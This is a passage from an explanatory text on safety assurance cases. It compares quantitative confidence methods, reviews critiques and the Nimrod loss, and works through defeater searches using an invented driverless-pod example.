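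In an example with invented figures, the claim is that the detector reports pedestrians in time at dusk. Before testing it, the engineers thought the claim was as likely to be true as false. The detector has since passed two tests, one on recordings and one on the track with dummies. The engineers measured the distances in both tests with the same laser rangefinder, and they think there is a 10 per cent chance that it reads too long. If it does, any detector would pass both tests. If the rangefinder is accurate, a good detector always passes and a bad one passes each test one time in ten.

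The chance that a bad detector passes both tests is:

*0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109*

A good detector always passes, so the probability that the claim is true is now:

*0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.109) = 0.90*

If the engineers had overlooked the shared rangefinder, they would have treated the tests as independent and arrived at a confidence of 0.97. The result also depends on their initial confidence. If they had started at 0.2 instead of 0.5, they would have ended at 0.70.

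Full probability tables become long when a statement depends on many others. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a shorter method by Hobbs and Lloyd. For each step of the argument, engineers choose whether the parent claim needs all its subclaims or only one. They also give each subclaim a weight and add a "leakage" value for whatever the subclaims leave unexplained.

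A mistake in a network's inputs is easy to miss. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses a network to model software testing, including the chance that the test oracle that judges the outcomes is itself faulty. The paper reports a 33 per cent chance that an incorrect system passes its tests, but its printed probabilities give about 14 per cent. The reported results fit if the software used 86 per cent, instead of the printed 30, for the chance that an incorrect system passes when the oracle is faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the inputs as "plucked from the air" and are more interested in how the parts affect one another, so the mistake does little harm to their argument. In a real safety case, a similar mistake could make a good test look nearly worthless, or make a nearly worthless test look good.

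### Dempster-Shafer theory

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes the two by letting a person leave part of their belief uncommitted. In an example from *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015), someone might assign 0.2 to an indicator light being on and 0.5 to it being off, leaving 0.3 uncommitted.

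In their method for safety cases, confidence and uncertainty add up to one, and there is no disbelief. If two pieces of evidence each support a claim on their own, the rule is:

*confidence in the claim = p × B + q × C − p × q × B × C*

B and C are the confidence in each piece of evidence, and p and q are how strongly each piece would support the claim if it were sound. For the dusk claim, the engineers might set B and C at 0.9 because of the doubt about the rangefinder, and p and q at 0.9 because a sound test catches nine bad detectors in ten. The result is 0.96.

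This is close to the 0.97 from the network that left out the shared rangefinder, because the rule also treats the two tests as independent. The engineers can correct for this by making the rangefinder a separate premise. If the rangefinder is accurate, the two tests together give a confidence of 0.99, and multiplying by 0.9 for the rangefinder gives 0.89. The two theories then differ by about 0.01, whereas accounting for the shared rangefinder lowers the confidence by about 0.07 in both.

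In the Bayesian network, the remaining 0.10 is the probability that the detector is not good enough. In the Dempster-Shafer calculation, the remaining 0.11 is belief that the engineers have not committed either way, so none of it counts against the detector.

Guiochet and colleagues use another rule when a claim needs both of its subclaims. Under this rule, full confidence in both subclaims gives the claim a confidence equal to the average of their weights, which can be oddly low. If braking has a weight of 1 and a warning sound has a weight of 0.2, perfect evidence for both gives a confidence of only 0.6, even though the sound hardly matters.

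### Subjective logic

Subjective logic builds on the same idea, but keeps disbelief and can calculate its inputs from test results. With r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are:

*belief = r / (r + s + 2)*

*disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)*

*uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)*

A fourth number, the base rate, is the share of the uncertainty counted as favourable when calculating a single probability. It is often 0.5.

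In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) apply this to a model that recognises signs for construction sites. In their test, the model found 500 signs and missed 10, which gives a belief of 0.977, a disbelief of 0.020 and an uncertainty of 0.004. These values hold only if the camera is working properly and the weather is within its specification. Herd and colleagues judged that assumption "very likely true with high confidence", which they converted into an expected probability of 0.91. They had no information about what would happen if the assumption failed, so they treated that case as completely uncertain, with an expected probability of 0.5.

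Their rule for combining these opinions gives the main claim an expected probability of 0.98. Ordinary probability gives less:

*0.91 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.94*

The higher figure implies a base rate of about 0.98, so almost all of the remaining uncertainty counts in the system's favour. Herd and colleagues also report a more cautious figure of 0.90, the lower end of a 95 per cent interval, to show how uncertain the result is.

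A harder problem is that the belief does not measure confidence in the claim it is attached to. Herd and colleagues' claim is that the model classifies each construction sign correctly, and ten misses refute it. The 0.977 estimates the proportion of signs that the model finds. Similarly, the pods' dusk test, with 2,000 successes and no failures, would get a belief of 0.999, although it cannot show that late reports stay within the limit of 3 in 100,000.

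### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. In most of the papers, the only evidence was an example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then changed it to look for implausible answers, and found some for nine of the 12 proposals. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce and one had an example unsuitable for the exercise.

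One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns a system with 21 hazards. Its safety argument has two claims. The first is that engineers have eliminated hazards 1 to 20, supported by a formal verification result for each. The second is that hazard 21 has a probability below one in a million, supported by a fault tree analysis and tests. In the proposal under review, which uses Dempster-Shafer theory, an assessor gives each piece of evidence three scores, for how far it is sufficient, insufficient and uncertain. Graydon and Holloway gave every verification result 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1; the fault tree 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2; and the tests 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

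They then changed the ratings for hazard 20 to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, as if its verification had gone badly wrong. Finally, they kept those ratings but described hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard.

| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence is good | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 | Acceptable |
| The evidence for hazard 20 is bad | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 | Acceptable |
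| The same, with hazards 1 to 19 merged | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 | Unacceptable |

In the second version, the bad result barely changes the total because it is one of 21 equally weighted results. An engineer who trusted the verdict might not investigate a hazard that could kill someone. The third version has the same system and evidence as the second but the opposite verdict. A company could therefore improve its score by dividing well-controlled hazards into smaller ones.

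Another proposal, based on a Bayesian network, gave 89 per cent confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85 per cent confident that the hazard list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence in the list to 0.1 per cent, the result fell only to 86 per cent. In a third proposal, a questionnaire asks whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled the hazard list. The answer would be yes even if that information showed they were incompetent.

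Supporters of these methods could reply that a sensible assessor would give a serious hazard more weight. Graydon and Holloway kept the weights from the original examples, and they point out that the papers give no other guidance on choosing them. They also accept that a method might be accurate in most cases and wrong only in unusual ones, but showing this would take studies of ordinary analysts using it on ordinary arguments.

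Only two of the proposals had been tested on people. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated argument steps, and the method's predictions differed from their ratings by about as much as the students' own ratings differed when they rated a step again. But the researchers had used the same students' ratings to set up the method. After a presentation of the other proposal, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

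Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is strong evidence that they work, although they do not think the underlying theories of probability are wrong. As a first check of the techniques, researchers could give several people the same argument and see whether they arrive at similar figures.

### Soundness before numbers

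Bloomfield and Rushby reply that calculating a probability should not replace checking the logic. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first judge, yes or no, whether the argument is sound. Every reasoning step has to hold, and every piece of evidence has to be strong enough for its claim. The assessors then look for reasons to doubt the case, and calculate a probability only if the case withstands them.

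To judge whether evidence is strong enough, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the result would be if the claim were true (T) with how likely it would be if the claim were false (F). One measure they describe is:

*(T − F) / (T + F)*

For the recordings test at dusk, T is 1 and F is 0.19, so the measure is 0.68. For the track test with the hosed-down surface, the measure is zero as evidence about detection in rain, because a detector that fails in rain would be just as likely to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades to exact figures here, since the main benefit comes from asking the question.

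They also no longer recommend multiplying confidence or adding up doubts throughout a case, because the resulting confidence is always very low in a large case and barely reflects how the argument works. They now recommend these rules only for some steps, and say assessors should choose a rule that fits the way the subclaims support the parent claim.

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Result for 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 |
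|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply the confidence in each, given the ones before (here 0.90, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each deals with a separate share of the concerns | Take a weighted average (here with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | 0.87 |
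| One covers all the concerns that the others cover | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each is an independent check on the same concerns | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

Depending on the rule used to combine them, the same three ratings can give an overall confidence anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, so choosing the wrong rule can cause a larger error than misjudging the evidence. The rule that gives the highest result requires the evidence to be independent, which is hard to demonstrate. The two dusk tests seemed independent, for example, but both relied on the same rangefinder.

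Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. In the example with 21 hazards, the soundness check protects against the bad evidence. The claim that hazard 20 has been eliminated lacks adequate support, so the case fails before any calculation. The weighted average alone would still be about 0.77 if the hazards had equal weights. The weighted average does solve the problem of merged hazards, because a merged hazard takes on the combined weight of its parts and the total stays the same.

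However, the soundness check relies on assessors to notice when an argument has left something out and to set the threshold for adequate evidence. Near that threshold, a slight difference in the quality of one piece of evidence can decide whether the whole case passes.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the final number mainly for comparison. It can show which parts of an argument are weak, or how much confidence a developer gives up by doing less work on a less dangerous system. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides from Rushby's research institute, SRI, also rules out using the number for overall decisions.

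### What practitioners do

Engineers who write safety cases seem to make little use of these calculations, according to Diemert and Weber. In interviews, they and a colleague asked 19 practitioners how they gain confidence in a case. The most common methods were review by colleagues, searching for defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) and comparing the case with a checklist.

The practitioners preferred qualitative methods. They worried that numerical methods might not be trustworthy, took extra work, lacked guidance, relied on subjective inputs and produced results that were hard to interpret. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common these views are across the industry, and the popularity of peer review does not show that it catches important errors.

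### Certus

Diemert and Weber designed a language called Certus to meet some of these objections. An engineer rates evidence with grades such as "low", "high" or "very high" instead of a number. Each grade is a fuzzy set, meaning a range that values can belong to fully or partly. "High", for example, fully includes confidence from 0.6 to 0.8, and partly includes values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9.

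The engineer also writes a rule for each step of the argument. In Diemert and Weber's example, an adaptive cruise control system, inspecting the source code can give at most high confidence that a function behaves correctly, however good the inspection. Another rule limits how much dismissing a doubt about a claim can raise confidence in it. For the pods, a rule could cap confidence in the main claim at the level of confidence that the hazard list is complete. That would prevent a result like the 86 per cent in Graydon and Holloway's example.

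A reviewer can read and dispute such a rule much more easily than a table of conditional probabilities. But Certus also has a ready-made rule that roughly averages the grades, which can hide a bad result in the same way as the older methods. If 20 hazards have very high confidence and one has zero, this rule gives "high", while a rule that takes the lowest grade would give "zero".

Diemert and Weber compared the cruise control result with the 0.39 that a Bayesian network gave for the same argument, and considered the two consistent. Agreement between them does not show that either is right, and Diemert and Weber acknowledge that researchers still need to study whether Certus's results are trustworthy.

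### How much work the methods take

Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the effort for an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, close to the average of six published assurance cases. They assumed that engineers could use default settings for four steps in five in a typical scenario, but had to specify everything themselves in the worst one.

| Method | Typical decisions | Typical hours | Worst-case decisions | Worst-case hours |
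|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 | 18 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 | 34 |

Certus requires so much work in the worst case because it now has nine grades. A rule that lists every combination needs 81 lines for two subclaims and 729 for three. Typically, the work for all three methods grows roughly in proportion to the size of the argument.

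The hours are rough estimates because Diemert and Weber assumed the timings instead of measuring them. They allowed 30 seconds for each decision about combining claims and five minutes for each judgement about evidence. The Dempster-Shafer method requires two judgements about each piece of evidence, one on whether to accept it and one on how sure the assessor is. The second judgement accounts for 11 of the 12 extra hours this method takes compared with the Bayesian network. If an assessor could make both judgements in five minutes, the method would take about 15 hours, almost the same as the other two.

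Two or three days is short compared with the months that go into a large safety case, but five minutes is hardly enough to read a test record properly.

### A trial on a frontier AI model

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The case argued that the model could not give attackers significant help with cyberattacks. Using the older rules, they found that 95 per cent confidence in a fragment with only seven components required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in judgements about future events.

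One of their arguments was that developers would take a dangerous AI function offline within a week of a new kind of attack. They estimated the chances of detecting the attack in time, updating the safety case and removing the system at 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Adding up the doubts gave zero confidence, while multiplying the three estimates gave 22 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby later recalculated the example with their new method and also got 22 per cent, because each step depends on the ones before it. The score in this example is low because the estimates are weak, rather than because the rule is unsuitable.

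Barrett and colleagues also tried replacing a panel of human experts with language models that estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models can all make the same mistake. The researchers found credible numbers hard to obtain, but thought trying to produce them improved the safety case.

### Choosing between a number, a grade and a list of doubts

A number is most useful when it comes from counted data and a formula that others can check, as the upper limit on the pods' collision rate does. Numbers can also help engineers compare two ways of spending the same money. Suppose they can either check the rangefinder, reducing the chance that it reads too long from 10 to 1 per cent, or run a third test without checking it. In the Bayesian network, checking the rangefinder raises the probability of the dusk claim from 0.90 to 0.98, while the third test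 raises it only to 0.91. Checking the rangefinder is still better if the engineers start from a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, so they can act on the comparison without trusting the exact probabilities.

For evidence that can't be counted, such as how closely a staged conflict resembles a real one, a grade is more honest than a number, but it needs a written definition. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, when officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. The pod company could define "low" to mean that the pods may not carry passengers until the evidence improves. If a claim depends on all its subclaims, its grade should be no higher than their lowest grade.

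The people who decide whether to open the service also need a list of the remaining doubts. Before the Challenger space shuttle was lost in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that took too little account of those concerns. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that assessors sort doubts by how much harm could follow if they were justified. Serious doubts must be resolved, but minor ones can remain if there are few enough. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks the code might be tolerable when a hundred are not.

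For the pods, the list might include the 41 people missing from the dusk test, the unchecked rangefinder and the lack of recordings from June evenings. The company can record next to each doubt what would resolve it, how long that would take and who agreed to leave it open. A manager who reads that checking the rangefinder would take an afternoon will probably ask for the check before the first passenger gets in.

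## Looking for errors in the case, and whether assurance cases help

The people who decide whether to open the pod service can weigh only the doubts that someone has thought of and written down. Thinking of doubts and recording them usually falls to the engineers who built the pods, and they hope the service will open.

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, MIT professor Leveson argues that safety cases have a basic flaw, which is that people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether it is or not. She blames confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and to read unclear evidence in its favour. Her solution is to stop certifying systems based on an argument for their safety.

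Honest engineers can still show confirmation bias. Suppose that in a test, the pods' detector reports three of 2,000 pedestrians late. The engineers recheck the labels for those three, find that a labeller measured one distance wrongly, and correct it. This is reasonable, but nobody rechecks the labels for the other 1,997, where the same kind of mistake could be hiding a late report. Because the engineers recheck only the failures, their corrections can reduce the number of late reports but not increase it.

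Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and run back along the fuselage into a bay that contained a very hot pipe. Designers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the pipe in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

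According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, there is at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve that released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it were both working as designed, so a search for broken parts would not have found this hazard.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the aircraft's safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The manual compares several of the safety case's statements with the facts.

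| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout flights, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some was in poor condition |
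| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |
| Nothing about fuel from the valve reaching the bay | Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back |

The estimated leak rate was far too low. If it applied to a whole aircraft, a fleet would have to fly 26 million hours a year to have one leak a fortnight, which is equivalent to about 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night.

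A mechanic could have corrected most of these statements in an afternoon. But Haddon-Cave says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that nobody at the Nimrods' base helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the work went wrong. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The MOD team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. It later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off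 the work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Many of those years provided little evidence about the safety of the aircraft as it was flown in 2006, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about half as old as the fleet, and the RAF had been using the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s.

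### Whether the method was to blame

The review's summary does not support Leveson's claim that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. The summary also blames design flaws, budget cuts, reorganisation at the MOD and the conduct of particular managers, and it concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the MOD keep them but rename them "risk cases", to focus attention on "managing risk, not assuming safety". Hawkins observes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's, although the two reached different conclusions about what to do.

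The Nimrod is good evidence for Leveson's point about bias, because the people involved believed the conclusion before they started. It is weaker evidence for replacing safety cases with a prescribed process. In *NYTimes* (2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson argued that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because developers do not choose which information to give the regulator. But the MOD team had a safety management plan and did not follow it. Somebody still has to judge whether developers have carried out each step properly, and that person can be biased too.

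Ladkin (2014), in the same discussion, asked why the bias did not badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf, often while working for the manufacturer. The question is fair, but he offered no data on how often these engineers miss errors. Wilkinson points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that prescriptive rules also rest on a claim, which is that anyone who follows them will be safe. The objection is sound, though Wilkinson worked on Britain's offshore safety case rules and so had a stake in defending them.

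Leveson's own hazard analysis method, STPA, could help with accidents like the Nimrod's. Analysts begin with how the parts of a system control one another, rather than how each part might break. Leveson reports that when analysts applied STPA to an American missile defence system, they found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. Engineers could also use STPA to find the hazards for a safety case.

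### Searching for defeaters

The main reply to Leveson is to make the search for contrary facts part of the work. For each claim, each step of the argument and each piece of evidence, the engineers ask what would make it false or irrelevant. Every answer is a defeater, and they record it before they know whether it is justified. They then have three options:

- Resolve it, by showing that the doubt is unfounded or by changing the system so that it no longer applies.
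- Accept it as a residual doubt, and state it in the case with the reasons for accepting it.
- Withdraw the claim, or narrow it until the doubt no longer affects it.

Some doubts will always remain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults, which could always experience a third. They recommend keeping resolved defeaters on file as well, so that engineers don't repeat the work and reviewers can check the answers.

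Rae, whose work with Alexander on expert judgement appears above, suggested on the same mailing list asking which tests would reveal it if the system lacked the property it needs. Bishop (2014), in *Safety Cases*, agreed that a failed attempt to refute a claim can increase confidence in it. This works only if the attempt could have succeeded, which rules out the hosed-down track as a test of detection in rain.

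In eliminative argumentation, engineers build the whole case by looking for reasons to doubt its claims. Confidence in a claim grows as they eliminate those reasons, so ten more tests in sunshine add nothing if the remaining doubt is about rain. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University set out the idea in 2013 under the name "eliminative induction".

The method distinguishes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of a pod hitting a dummy. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a rangefinder that overestimates distances. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim even if the evidence is accurate, for instance because people in the recordings are easier to see than people in real conflicts. Engineers answer each defeater with evidence, then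 look for defeaters of that evidence, and stop when the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company had been preparing each argument twice, in GSN for outside auditors and as a Bayesian network to convince its own safety engineers. The company then added eliminative reasoning to its GSN diagrams. In one of the paper's examples, nobody disputes that the team received training, but a reviewer can doubt whether the training was any good. A plain GSN diagram could cite the attendance list and leave that doubt unstated.

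Engineers who want a case to pass can still raise weak doubts and dismiss them. It helps to also ask for doubts from people with other interests, such as the mechanics, a wheelchair user who crosses the campus every day, or a second team that gets credit for each serious error it finds.

### Defeater Cards

Engineers often record defeaters too briefly for anyone else to use them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard card for each defeater, organised around six questions.

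| Question | What the engineers record |
|---|---|
| What? | The claim or evidence in doubt, the doubt itself and who or what raised it |
| Why? | The reasons for the doubt, its assumptions and how serious it is |
| Who? | The reviewers' expertise and any software they used |
| When? | What triggers the problem, how often and at what stage of the system's life |
| Where? | The part of the system and the operating conditions |
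| How? | The remedy, the evidence that it works, its limits and the risk that remains |

The card also has a version number and a status, such as open or mitigated. Gohar and colleagues based its contents on 16 criteria for good documentation, which they drew from 46 papers. They tried out the format by filling in one card for a drone and one for a molecular program, which encodes logic in DNA and might one day control drug delivery. They published 12 more cards covering seven systems. They have not yet tested whether other engineers find more errors with the cards than without them.

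The drone card shows that a complete record can still contain mistakes. It concerns a system that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone may alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. Gohar and colleagues report delays of more than 1.5 seconds in two of eight test flights, and count these as violations of a two-second limit without explaining why. Elsewhere on the card, the problem appears in 15 of 100 missions. The remedy is to stop the camera from pointing towards the sun, which would not address the radar clutter in the card's description. A reviewer can spot these mistakes quickly because the card puts the cause, the figures and the remedy on one page.

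Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", where a company records many trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make its case look robust.

### Three defeaters for the pods

The pod company's engineers now look for defeaters in their own case. (The figures are again invented, and each defeater is treated separately.)

A reviewer sorts the 2,000 pedestrians in the dusk test recordings by height and finds no children. The campus has a nursery and holds open days, and about 1 per cent of the pods' conflicts are with children. Their absence is an undercutting defeater, because even if the recordings are accurate, they provide no evidence about children.

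The engineers run 300 trials at dusk with child-sized dummies. The detector reports six of them after the 12-metre mark, the latest at 9 metres. If the detector is late for one child in 50, children alone account for 20 late reports in every 100,000 conflicts. The claim allows only 3 for everyone, so the engineers have to withdraw it.

The engineers could slow the pods to 20 km/h. If a pod needs the full 12 metres to stop from 25 km/h on the wettest surface, including half a second to react, it needs about 8.2 metres from 20 km/h. A report at 9 metres would be early enough. But the engineers chose the 9-metre criterion after seeing the results, so they need new trials to test it. By the rule of three, they need 3,000 trials without a late report to show that the children's share is at most 1 in 100,000 conflicts. If every late report caused an injury, they would need 30,000 such trials to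 show that the pods meet the separate limit of one injury per 10,000 conflicts with children.

Until then, the company keeps the pods away from the nursery and suspends the service on open days. A child could still visit on an ordinary day, so the engineers list this as a residual doubt.

The test recordings include rain of up to 4 millimetres an hour, but the operational design domain allows up to 8. Heavier rain is so rare on the campus that filming enough of it would take most of a year. The company therefore withdraws its claim for heavier rain and lowers the domain's limit to 4 millimetres an hour.

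This creates a problem in another branch of the case. Ordinary showers now exceed the limit, so the pods leave their domain three times as often. The engineers had allowed 0.1 injury collisions per million kilometres for these occasions. If each one is as dangerous as before, the figure becomes 0.3. Adding the 0.7 for driving inside the domain brings the total to 1.0, which no longer meets the main claim's requirement of fewer than one. The company decides to keep the pods parked whenever more than 4 millimetres of rain is forecast. It then needs evidence that the forecasts are good enough.

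**The simulator brakes better than the vehicle.** The simulator's optimistic braking on wet paths (4.5 m/s² instead of 4) undermines the evidence that a pod fails to stop after a timely report in no more than 2 of 100,000 conflicts. In a million simulated conflicts, the pods originally failed to stop 10 times. With the correct braking, they fail 60 times, although the claim allows only 20. The injury estimate rises to:

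*10,000 × (3 + 6 + 2) / 100,000 + 0.1 = 1.2 injury collisions per million kilometres*

The engineers program the pods to brake earlier on wet paths and run the simulation again. In the new run, the pods fail to stop 8 times. The engineers also search the case for other claims that depend on the old simulator. They measured the braking with new brake pads, so they are still unsure how the pods brake with worn ones. They accept this doubt for three months, on condition that the workshop replaces the pads monthly while they test worn ones.

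### Common errors in safety arguments

Reviewers can also look for common errors. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists faults that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found in real safety cases. They include bare assertions, unstated assumptions and data of uncertain origin. The manual also summarises seven "traps" described by Tim Kelly of the University of York. The table applies some of these to the pods and adds a few other reasoning errors.

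| Error | Example | How a reviewer notices it |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion without an argument | "All hazards are under control; see the hazard table" | Open the table and count the hazards that are still open |
| Unstated assumption | The engineers tested the brakes on an empty pod, but the claim covers full ones | Ask what else must be true for the evidence to support the claim |
| Circular reasoning | The engineers trust the simulator because it matches the trials they used to adjust it | Trace both sides of the comparison back to their data |
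| Too much trust in a clean record | Two terms without an injury "prove" that the pods are safe | Calculate what the distance can support, and compare the conditions |
| Treating silence as good news | No passenger has reported a jammed door, but the pods offer no way to report one | Ask how a report would have reached the company |
| A term that changes meaning | "Pedestrian" includes people pushing bicycles in the claim but not in the test labels | Compare the definitions in the claim and the test |
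| Excuse for a known fault | The rear sensor fails in frost, "but the pods rarely reverse" | Check how often they reverse on frosty mornings |
| Describing the design instead of the machine | The workshop has disconnected a lens heater that the case relies on | Inspect a pod in service with the people who maintain it |
| Serious hazards lost in detail | Thirty pages on trapped fingers and one on crossings | List the hazards that could kill, and check the evidence for each |

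A good-looking diagram can make these errors harder to see. Kelly warns that people are easily dazzled by complex, coloured charts, and Haddon-Cave has seen GSN drawings several yards long. Kelly also thinks organisations pay more attention to the skills needed to write a case than to those needed to criticise one.

The company can estimate how many errors its reviewers have missed by having two of them work separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the errors, there are about 20 in total. Together they found 16, so they missed about 4. The number missed is probably higher, because two engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

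### What is known about the benefits

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, describe the evidence that safety cases are worth their cost as poor. All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed GSN and SACE, so they had little reason to understate the benefits. They take seven claims about assurance cases from a 2017 study by Rinehart and colleagues:

- They succeed where they are suitable.
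- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They meet the challenges of certifying modern systems.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

The first claim is almost impossible to refute, since anyone can explain a failure by saying the method was unsuitable. None of the seven is a direct claim that fewer people get hurt. Rinehart and colleagues relied entirely on published literature and interviews, and Habli and colleagues found very little systematic measurement in that literature. Reports of successful projects are hard to compare because the systems differ so much.

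Habli and colleagues argue that safety cases should be judged by whether they do more good than other uses of the same money, such as following detailed rules for one kind of product. They add that weak evidence for the method does not show it is ineffective, and that the evidence for most other safety activities is no better. The tool comparison in *ACCESS* does not supply the missing evidence, because it did not check whether the cases were correct.

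Accident counts are unlikely to show whether safety cases help. Suppose each operator without a safety case has one serious accident every ten years on average, and safety cases prevent one in five of these. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 3,500 years of operation in each group. With 100 operators in each group, the study would take 35 years.

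Offshore oil shows how hard it is to tell whether safety cases help. Wilkinson quotes Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He objects that she gave no source. The British figures he cites in reply begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect, so they can't show what the rules changed.

People who have worked with safety cases are fairly positive about them. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review of the British rules by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that they improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Opinions about the effect on safety culture were mixed but generally favourable, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. However,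 the review collected perceptions, and people who have spent months on a safety case may be reluctant to say the work was wasted.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further criticisms, including a lack of guidance on building effective arguments and a dependence on regulatory culture. Both would make results from one industry or country hard to apply to another. Experience on oil platforms may therefore be a poor guide to driverless pods, whose software can change every month.

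Smaller questions are much easier to test. Researchers could plant errors in a safety case, then ask one group of engineers to review it in the usual way and another to search for defeaters. If the usual review finds half of the errors and the search for defeaters finds 65 per cent, about 170 chances per group to find an error would probably be enough to detect the difference. Seventeen reviewers per group, each looking for ten planted errors, would provide that many, but the study would need more reviewers if some were much better than others.

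## Keeping the case valid after deployment

Parts of the case can become false after reviewers have examined it and the pods have started carrying passengers. Students may take a different path to lectures when a new building opens, or they may step out without looking once they learn that the pods always stop for them. The engineers also left some questions open, such as how often children visit on ordinary days, which they can answer only by watching the service.

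### Attaching an indicator to a claim

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold that shows when the claim no longer holds. The engineers have to decide what to measure, over what time or distance, which results require action, and what that action will be. For the pods, they might choose these indicators (the figures are again invented).

| Statement in the case | Measurement | Window | Threshold | Action |
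|---|---|---|---|---|
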